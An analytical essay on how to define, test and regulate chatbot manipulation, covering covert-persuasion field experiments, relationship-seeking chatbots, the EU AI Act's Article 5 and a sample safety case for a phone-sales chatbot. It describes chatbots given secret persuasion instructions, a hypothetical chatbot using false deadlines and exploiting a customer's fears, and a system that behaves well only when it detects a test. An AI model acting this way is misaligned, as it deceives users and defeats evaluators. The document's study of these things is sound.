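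McLean traces the failure to feedback. This version of noninterference still holds if one program sends its output to the other and gets nothing back. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves it too. Another solution is to require a property that holds however the systems are connected, such as the "restrictiveness" that McCullough (1990) describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) argues for such properties partly because vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their products work. The phone company has this difficulty with the video app.

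The theorems concern what an observer can deduce, so they don't settle whether freedom from manipulation composes. But they suggest looking for problems where there is feedback, since these security properties can break down there. Every conversation with a chatbot contains feedback, because the chatbot's message affects the customer's reply and her reply affects the next message.

### Could there be an influence budget?

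Differential privacy, a standard mathematical definition of privacy for published statistics, does compose. A release of statistics satisfies it with privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record never makes any output more than e^ε times as likely. Engineers achieve this by adding random noise. When an organization publishes several releases about the same people, the losses add, so ten releases with ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most 1. The organization can set a limit on the total loss in advance and stop publishing when it is reached.

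An influence budget would work the same way. Each message would use up part of a fixed allowance, and the chatbot would stop trying to sell plan B once the allowance ran out. The author would first need a unit of influence. Percentage points would work poorly because the same message adds half a point for a customer who starts at 10% and 1.25 points for one near 50%. Log-odds avoid that problem in the sixty-message example, but only because the example assumes that every message adds the same amount to the log-odds.

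Real messages may not behave like this. Suppose "Your data use is rising" and "Plan B never slows down" each have no effect alone, but together they raise sales by 10 points. If the company counted only the effect each message had alone, its budget would record no influence. A sound budget would have to count the largest effect each message could have on any customer after any possible conversation. In differential privacy, engineers can prove such a worst-case limit because they control the noise. They don't control how customers react, so they lack the numbers they would need to use the addition rule.

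It is possible to get a guarantee by limiting the chatbot instead of the customer. Let π be the company's chatbot and π₀ a reference chatbot without the sales instructions. Suppose that, after any conversation h, no message m is more than e^ε times as likely to come from π as from π₀:

π(m | h) ≤ e^ε π₀(m | h)

Then after n messages,

P(Y = B | do(π)) ≤ e^(nε) P(Y = B | do(π₀))

This holds regardless of the customer's psychology, as long as she reacts only to the messages and not to which chatbot wrote them. A given conversation then has the same effect on her with either chatbot, and only the probability of that conversation differs.

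The guarantee doesn't require a human model, but it is very restrictive. If 10% of customers choose B with the reference chatbot, guaranteeing that the figure stays below 15% over sixty messages requires ε to be at most about 0.0068. Each message could then be at most 0.7% more likely than it would be from the reference chatbot, so the company's instructions could have almost no effect, good or bad. The guarantee also doesn't show that the reference chatbot is free of manipulation.

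### Eight weeks of covert argument

The alternative is to randomize the whole sequence and measure the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that did this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot service, with web search and a choice of two models, and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

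They then randomly assigned 1,422 people to a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used the service without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified service, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid participants in every group for each week they held at least ten conversations.

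| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the argument, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

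The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, and the 1-point shift in support was not significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth, with estimates ranging from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations and none significantly different from zero.

This is weak evidence that small influences don't accumulate, because participants received so few of them. In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, and only 44% ever received an argument for the side it was supposed to take. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page to create more openings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose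 assistant has few natural opportunities to argue for a particular policy, but much weaker evidence about the effect sixty arguments would have.

Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive an argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. They also used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings there would be. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may simply be much weaker than a sustained argument. But we can't learn much about a long sequence by comparing about one conversation with about two.

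Fading may also have kept the effect small. In an earlier pilot on the same service, instructions to defend social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with instructions to give a balanced account. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended, a loss of nearly a fifth per week. If the effects of sales messages faded at this rate, sixty weekly messages would leave the phone company's customer at about 12.5%, and sixty daily ones at about 30%. A specification should therefore limit how often the chatbot may raise plan B as well as how strongly it may argue.

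The result also shows that a limit on average effects can reveal little about a chatbot's purpose. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect was 0.069 standard deviations, so the chatbot would have passed a limit of 0.1. But it had secret instructions to argue against each user's view, and a specification against hidden influence would forbid those instructions.

The small effect shouldn't reassure the phone company much either. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the researchers' service, but customers open the phone chatbot to discuss plans, so every chat is an opportunity to promote B. In the experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the service biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they sent about as many messages as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion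 drove them away.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied much more regular exposure. Researchers at Oxford University and AISI assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, by adjusting a language model's internal activity. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship with the user.

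At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a measure of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may reflect the approaching end of the study rather than steadily growing attachment.

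A second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. In that group, talking to a relationship-seeking version had no significant effect on how much people wanted AI companionship in the future. Among people who had daily conversations for four weeks, it raised that wish by nearly 6 points. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those within each study. Still, a test of single conversations would miss this pattern. The pattern also resembles the case of the customer with the rising phone bill, because people who have come to want more companionship may approve of a chatbot they would not have chosen a month earlier.

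Someone writing an influence budget also can't assume that halving the friendliness halves the influence, because attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and weaker with the most extreme one. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks, so the attachment brought no measurable benefit.

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on preferences from single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing. A phone company that surveyed customers after each chat would have a similar problem. It could learn whether customers enjoyed the chats, but it would also have to ask how they would feel about losing the chatbot, and compare their answers over several months with those of customers who had only the leaflet.

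## Applying the legal tests for prohibited manipulation

A phone company that sells plans in the European Union can't rely only on a definition of manipulation that it has chosen itself, because the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative AI systems. Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is a single long sentence, Article 5(1)(a), and it applies only if all of these are true:

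- someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- as a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
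- this causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

The Act doesn't define most of these terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, gives the fullest official interpretation. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

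### Evidence for each element

| Element | Evidence that could establish it | Who holds the evidence | When a tester can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Instructions, training rewards, chat logs, price list | The company and the developer of its model | Mostly before release |
| Objective of distorting behaviour | Instructions, training rewards, internal documents | The company and the developer | Before release, with access to the records |
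| Effect of distorting behaviour | A randomized trial that also tests what people understood | Whoever runs the trial | Before release on volunteers, or afterwards on customers |
| A decision not otherwise taken | A trial, but only for groups | Nobody, for a single customer | Hardly at all for a single customer |
| Harm that has happened | Bills, debts, medical records | Customers, banks, doctors | After the harm |
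| Harm that is reasonably likely | Risk assessments, complaints, results from similar systems | Mostly the company | Before release, as a forecast |
| Exploited vulnerability, under 5(1)(b) | The customer data the system receives, and how its messages change with that data | The company | Before release |

The Commission counts a technique as subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. Franklin and colleagues had adopted nearly the same list. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook other content. A chatbot that mentions only the complaints about plan A arguably does this, though few people would call that subliminal.

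The Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from human ratings, even if no person intended the manipulation. It excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the developer took suitable precautions against significant harm. A tester could check whether behaviour is incidental by running the chatbot many times with similar customers. If it mentions missed calls to nearly every customer who seems lonely, the behaviour is unlikely to be incidental.

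Deception is the easiest technique to establish, because a tester can compare the chatbot's messages with the price list. The Commission makes an allowance for systems that occasionally invent facts, if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. It also gives the example of a system that behaves well only while it detects a test, which would undermine most of the evidence a tester can collect before release.

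Impairment is harder to measure, partly because the Commission sets a high standard for an informed decision. The person must understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. None of the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip study suspected that chance had decided which side the agent took, so by this standard none of them was fully informed. Much therefore depends on the word "appreciably", which has no numerical threshold. A tester could at least ask customers after the chat which plan is cheaper for them, and compare their answers with those of customers who read the leaflet.

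The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" refers to what an individual would otherwise have done, which can't be determined from sales figures. The phone company's figures show only that between 40% and 100% of those who bought B after the chat would otherwise have chosen A. Unaided choice may also be the wrong baseline, because the Commission requires a causal link between the technique and the behaviour. That suggests comparing the chatbot with an honest version. If the honest version sold B to 45% of customers, the lower end of the range would fall from 40% to 10%.

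The Commission avoids much of this difficulty by following consumer law, which requires only that a practice be likely to change decisions. It normally considers an average member of the group that the system targets, so a randomized trial is useful evidence. But when the messages are highly personalized, or the harm falls on a vulnerable group, authorities may examine specific individuals instead. They can then hardly avoid asking what each person would have decided without the practice, and a trial is least informative in these cases.

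Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission looks at its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, as well as how vulnerable the victims are, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure, so a tester may not see it until long after release.

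Harm also has to be reasonably foreseeable. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water, and some will foreseeably follow the advice and have a heart attack. The system is illegal even if its provider never intended the harm, because it can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider took no suitable precautions. An auditor can check a provider's precautions fairly easily by asking which risks it identified, what it tested and what it changed. This shows how careful the provider was, but not whether its chatbot manipulates anyone.

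### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion is open about the system's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits weaknesses or biases, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

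The Commission illustrates the difference between persuasion and manipulation with two systems that read customers' emotions. One does this with the customers' knowledge to give them better support, which counts as persuasion. The other secretly detects when someone is likely to buy and offers products at higher prices, which counts as manipulation. A language course may also use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster if it tells them it is doing so and they freely agree.

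These examples are easy to judge because openness and the customer's interests support the same conclusion. The two conflicted in the e-book experiment when Salvi and colleagues labelled the sponsored books, since the promotion was then open but still served the seller. The Commission gives no rule for weighing openness against whose interests the influence serves. It does say that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and that personalized advertising is acceptable if it avoids the forbidden techniques.

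Some systems use a forbidden technique and are still legal. The Commission describes a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant for a while, but the long-term health benefits outweigh the discomfort, so the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. Training exercises that send employees fake phishing messages are legal for similar reasons. However, the therapy chatbot would fail a specification that treats bypassing reason as wrong in itself.

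### The phone chatbot under Article 5

A hypothetical bad version of the phone chatbot has instructions to sell plan B, and its training rewarded sales. A customer mentions that he lies awake worrying about losing touch with his daughter. The chatbot writes about missed calls and falsely says that the offer on B ends tonight. The customer signs a two-year contract that costs €10 a month more than plan A, although A would have met his needs.

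The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and using his worry closely resembles the Commission's example of secretly reading emotions to make sales. The instructions and the training reward are good evidence of an objective. A trial could show whether the two tactics change what people buy. Nobody can prove that this man would otherwise have chosen A, but on the Commission's reading, an authority need only show that the tactics were likely to have that effect.

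The remaining test is whether the harm is "significant". He loses €240 over two years, which probably isn't significant for most customers. If the chatbot did the same to 5% of the company's two million customers, they would lose €24 million in total. The Commission treats scale as relevant but expects the effects on individuals to be material in every case. So this chatbot probably doesn't break Article 5(1)(a), even though it lied to customers and exploited their fears.

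The outcome could depend on the customer. An extra €10 a month could help push someone already behind on her rent into default. The chatbot might also sell the worried man one extra service after another, or make his insomnia much worse. A company can look for such cases before release by running the chatbot on the files of customers in financial difficulty, but it can't know how many would default.

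Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect the worried man. The Commission excludes loneliness from this ban because anyone can experience it, though exploiting loneliness may still fall under 5(1)(a). Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation. Suppose the company's files show which customers have missed payments, and the chatbot recommends costlier plans to them. A tester could show that the chatbot is using this information by changing only the payment record and comparing the recommendations. Targeting people by phone model would not normally count, since it reveals too little about whether they belong to a vulnerable group.

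A company that complies with Article 5 can therefore truthfully advertise only that its chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm by the means the Act forbids, not that the chatbot doesn't manipulate people.

### Other legal tests

The chatbot is more likely to break consumer law. As the Commission notes, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision, such as buying a phone plan, that they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision, so the chatbot that mentions only the complaints about plan A could break consumer law too.

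The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Courts and authorities decide how such a person would typically react, and nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of customers changed their minds. The Commission advises them to use behavioural evidence, so a trial would help, but there is no set percentage-point threshold at which the company fails. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may also impair an average consumer's decisions.

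The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. An authority therefore needs only the message and the price list to show that the false deadline is unfair. It doesn't have to measure any effect on customers or judge their state of mind.

The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, again without requiring significant harm. The Commission treats such "dark patterns" as an example of the techniques in Article 5(1)(a), but they violate that article only if they are likely to cause significant harm. A phone company's own sales page is probably not legally an online platform, since it doesn't publish content on its users' behalf. The Digital Services Act's rule could apply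 if the company sold its plans through a chatbot on a large marketplace.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists along with cybersecurity, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice for these models describes this risk as strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore concerns what a model makes possible on a large scale, and a single phone company's sales pitch would hardly count. Signing the code does not give a developer a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only official harmonized standards do, and the Commission had not yet requested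 any for general-purpose models.

In the United States, California and New York have laws on companion chatbots that are much easier to check. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires reminders, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that the user isn't talking to a human. California requires reminders at the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. A tester can check the reminders by running test conversations and timing them. However, a chatbot could give every reminder on time and still make a lonely user dependent on it. Both laws also exclude chatbots that only provide customer service, so the phone chatbot would probably not have to comply.

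### Enforcement as of December 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Accounts differ on when enforcement began. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2025, when the rules on penalties took effect. The European Parliament gives August 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

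In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. This doesn't show that companies were complying, because some countries were late in appointing authorities and enforcement powers are spread across different authorities. Ireland, for example, planned to divide enforcement of the bans among its central bank, media regulator, data protection authority and workplace commission.

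Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority. Complaints may not help much against hidden influence, because a customer who doesn't notice it has no reason to complain. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, which matters more here because the company holds most of the evidence.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording on manipulation. According to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force and increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover non-consensual sexual images of real people and material showing child sexual abuse.

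The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both the model and the system. It supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines too. A model developer's own chatbot would usually fall under the AI Office, while a phone company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model would answer to a national authority. If the phone company and the model's developer dispute whether manipulation came from the model or the sales instructions, each may hold part of the evidence, and different authorities may supervise them.

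### Sharper terms or open ones

In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Franklin and colleagues proposed clearer terms that would extend the ban to distorted preferences as well as behaviour, because an AI system can change what someone wants long before they act on it. Under the final text, a chatbot that spent a year making customers more anxious about data might escape the ban until the anxiety affected a purchase. Adding preferences would close this gap, but a regulator would then have to show how customers' preferences would have developed without the chatbot.

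They also proposed four conditions for an informed decision. The person must understand the information, the information must be accurate, she must not have been manipulated, and she must understand the AI's influence. The first two would give a tester something definite to check. The third makes the definition circular, because the Act uses "informed decision" to define which manipulation it bans.

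Their definition of deception would have required intent by the AI system and likely significant harm. The Commission's reading covers misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people, whether or not anyone intended it, and that effect is easier to establish than a neural network's intent.

The Future of Privacy Forum finds the threshold for the bans high and some of the conditions highly subjective. Its example is influence on how people form values and opinions, which the Commission includes in its account of subliminal techniques. Vague terms are a particular problem when the fines are so large, because a company can't tell in advance whether a new feature is legal. Because the fines are so large, the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. This protects companies from surprises, but doubtful cases will tend to go unpunished.

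There is a good case for keeping some terms open. A company could design its chatbot to get around any fixed list of techniques, and the list would soon be out of date. Franklin and colleagues recommend a general term instead of a list for the psychological traits that a system might exploit, such as suggestibility, because researchers will keep discovering new ones. Open terms also let courts respond to tactics that nobody had thought of in 2024.

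Consumer law combines the two approaches, with a general ban and a blacklist of practices that are prohibited without further analysis. Legislators could do the same for AI by adding to Article 5 a few tactics that a tester can confirm from records, such as setting false deadlines or raising prices for customers who have just disclosed a debt. They would have to drop the significant-harm requirement for these tactics, or the chatbot with the false deadline would still comply with Article 5.

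The new ban on sexual images offers another model. It covers systems designed to produce such images and systems for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if adequate safeguards are missing (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A tester can establish that by repeating a set of prompts and looking at the results. The same wording would work for a false deadline, which is false regardless of who reads it. It would work less well for the message about missed calls, because the tester could reproduce the message but not the man's sleeplessness.

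## Assembling the evidence into a claim that can be accepted or rejected

The law leaves much of a specification open, so some developers of large models have begun to write their own rules. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

### A developer's threshold

Under the current wording of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and one could reasonably expect severe additional harm as a result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It is mainly concerned that someone could misuse a model to manipulate people on a large scale, so it has similar thresholds for help with weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful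 manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, as a "dual-use" capability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold to one model. The table shows how the threshold and the test fill in the five blanks.

| Blank | The threshold | The test of Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model without safeguards against misuse | The model, with instructions to persuade and a list of manipulative tactics it could use |
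| Human variable | Beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Opinions on a numerical scale, and willingness to donate or sign a petition |
| Baseline | No generative AI | Flashcards with common arguments |
| Forbidden relation | Substantial change that leads to severe harm | Higher odds of a change in belief or behaviour |
| Tolerance and people | "Substantially", with no number and no named population | An alert threshold, with no number given, for participants in Britain |

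If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, which it defines as an assessable argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Its own governance body would then have to accept the remaining risk before a general release. The company would violate the rule only by releasing the model without that approval, so the rule restricts what the company does, not how the model treats a user. In some other fields, the company also has lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It has none for manipulation, so a model that talked thousands of phone customers into paying €10 a month too much would probably not come near any threshold.

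In the Gemini 3 Pro study, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards instead. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs or behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used manipulative cues more often, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user decide. Google DeepMind still judged the model mainly on efficacy, because its critical threshold concerns misuse. It concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold, which it sets slightly lower.

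Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 against the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and still below the alert threshold. If a phone company's chatbot had an effect that large on sales, the share of customers choosing plan B would rise from 45% after the leaflet to about 75%. That is a rise of about 30 points, six times the 5 points the phone company's rule allows. A model can therefore pass its developer's test and still break the phone company's rule, so the company needs its own evidence.

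Later documents follow the same approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports that the model has some ability to influence people but is below the alert threshold, and adds that the company's tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, devotes more than a dozen pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. However, its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cybersecurity and weapons but none for manipulation.

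### The phone company's case

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about a system holds, with its evidence and assumptions listed. It should start from the decision it is meant to support. Here, the phone company has to decide whether to offer its chatbot to customers for the next six months. The top claim might be:

> From January to June 2027, when adult customers in Britain use version 3 of the chatbot once to choose between plans A and B, fewer than 1% of its replies contain a false deadline, a guilt trip or an appeal to a personal worry. Among customers for whom A is cheaper, the chatbot raises the share who choose B by less than 5 percentage points compared with the leaflet.

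The claim names the users, task, version and period, and doesn't contain the word "manipulation". The claim's second sentence covers only customers for whom A is cheaper, because an honest explanation should usually make them less likely to choose B, so good advice will seldom cause the chatbot to fail.

Four sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What voids it |
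|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot receives only the price list, the customer's past data use and what she types | Proved, from the code that assembles its input | No other data reaches the model | A new data field, or a memory of earlier chats |
| The company's training never rewarded sales, ratings or chat length | Proved, from the training code and data | The audited code is the code that ran | Any further training |
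| Fewer than 1% of replies contain a listed tactic | Tested, on 10,000 replies | Test chats resemble real ones, and the people checking them recognize the tactics | A new model version or new instructions |
| Among customers for whom A is cheaper, the share choosing B rises by less than 5 points | Measured, in a randomized trial | Participants react as customers will, and the leaflet is fair | A new model version, new instructions, new prices or a new group of customers |

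Suppose an automated grader flags 500 of the 10,000 test replies. People read all 500 and find a listed tactic in 40, which is 0.4% of the 10,000. They also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find no listed tactics. The grader could still have missed tactics in up to about 0.3% of the unflagged replies (3/1,000). Adding this to the 0.4%, with an allowance for chance in that figure, gives a true rate of at most about 0.8%, so the company can accept the sub-claim.

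In the trial, 1,000 customers for whom A is cheaper talk to the chatbot and another 1,000 read the leaflet. If 21% of the first group and 20% of the second choose B, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 points, and the company can accept this sub-claim too. With the same percentages but only 300 people in each group, the upper end would be about 6.4 points, and the company would have to reject the claim or run a larger trial.

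The two proofs are meant to make up for a weakness of the trial, which could easily miss a tactic that works on one customer in a thousand, but they don't establish any part of the top claim. The chatbot is less likely to have such a tactic if the company never rewarded it for finding one and never gave it records of who is vulnerable. The company can only judge how much less likely, and should say so, because readers may otherwise think "proved" applies to the whole case.

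The phone company also needs a strict rule about updates. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment of an updated model only if the model's capabilities have risen materially and it believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This makes sense for a capability threshold, but a model's habits can change even if its capabilities don't. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT and Claude models had improved since an earlier test, while Gemini models had got worse. The phone company should therefore treat any new version as voiding the last two sub-claims. If it rents the model from another firm, the contract should require notice of updates. Every night, a simple program could compare the model version, instructions and data fields with those listed in the case, and send customers to the leaflet if anything has changed.

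### How a bad chatbot could pass

The company might choose a definition of manipulation because its chatbot passes it. Suppose a trial shows a rise of 12 points among customers for whom A is cheaper, and the company then counts only customers who say they felt pressured. If it had registered its definition before the trial, anyone could see the change. A tester could also instruct a version of the chatbot to sell B by any means and put it through the same tests. If that version passes, the definition is too weak.

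Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro mainly on efficacy, even though the cue rate was the measure that had got worse. This might raise a similar suspicion, but the company gave a reason for its choice and had published the threshold two months before the report. That offers some protection, although the same company wrote the threshold, ran the main tests and judged the results.

A badly chosen baseline can also hide an effect. Gemini 3 Pro had a clear effect compared with flashcards but no significant effect compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reported both comparisons, but the second alone would have made the model look harmless. The phone company could hide an effect in the same way by comparing its new chatbot only with last year's. It should report the share of people choosing B after the leaflet and after each version of the chatbot, not just one difference.

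Google DeepMind's framework has a weakness of this kind. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do, because a release adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already available. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, they could all release equally manipulative models and each say that its own made little difference.

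The third mistake is to apply evidence from one group to another. The participants in the Gemini 3 Pro study lived in Britain, but the threshold isn't limited to any country, and the company's larger study found that people in India reacted differently. A company can make this mistake within one country too. Suppose the phone chatbot has a 20-point effect on customers who are behind on their bills and none on anyone else. If 5% of trial participants are behind, the average effect is 1 point. If the company then offers the same chatbot to a group in which 30% are behind, the average effect is 6 points and the top claim is false.

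The company could discover this by comparing trial participants with actual users on facts in its files, such as age and missed payments, and recalculating the average effect for the actual mix of users. But it needs a good estimate of the effect on each kind of customer, so it may have to recruit extra people who are behind on their bills.

### False precision

Someone could object that an assurance case makes guesswork look exact. The limits of 1% and 5 points are precise, but the case also depends heavily on whether the trial participants resemble customers and whether the list of tactics is the right one, and no confidence interval covers either. If each of the four sub-claims has a 5% chance (itself a guess) of resting on a false assumption, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 20%. Yet a reader who sees "95% confidence" next to the trial may think it applies to the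 whole case.

Developers' own assessments have this problem too. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the April 2026 update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

The objection is right about the numbers, but a company that simply announces that its chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone is making similar assumptions, and its critics can't tell which ones to challenge. If the phone company publishes its case, a debt charity can point out that the trial included hardly any people like its clients, and the company will have to recruit some or narrow its claim. A rival can show that the leaflet leaves out the complaints about B, which would undermine the baseline.

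This defence works only if critics can see enough of the case. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports that an odds ratio of 3.6 didn't reach the alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't argue that it is too high. The phone company could avoid this problem by publishing its limits and results, letting an outside body reject the case, and stating in advance which findings would make it withdraw the chatbot.
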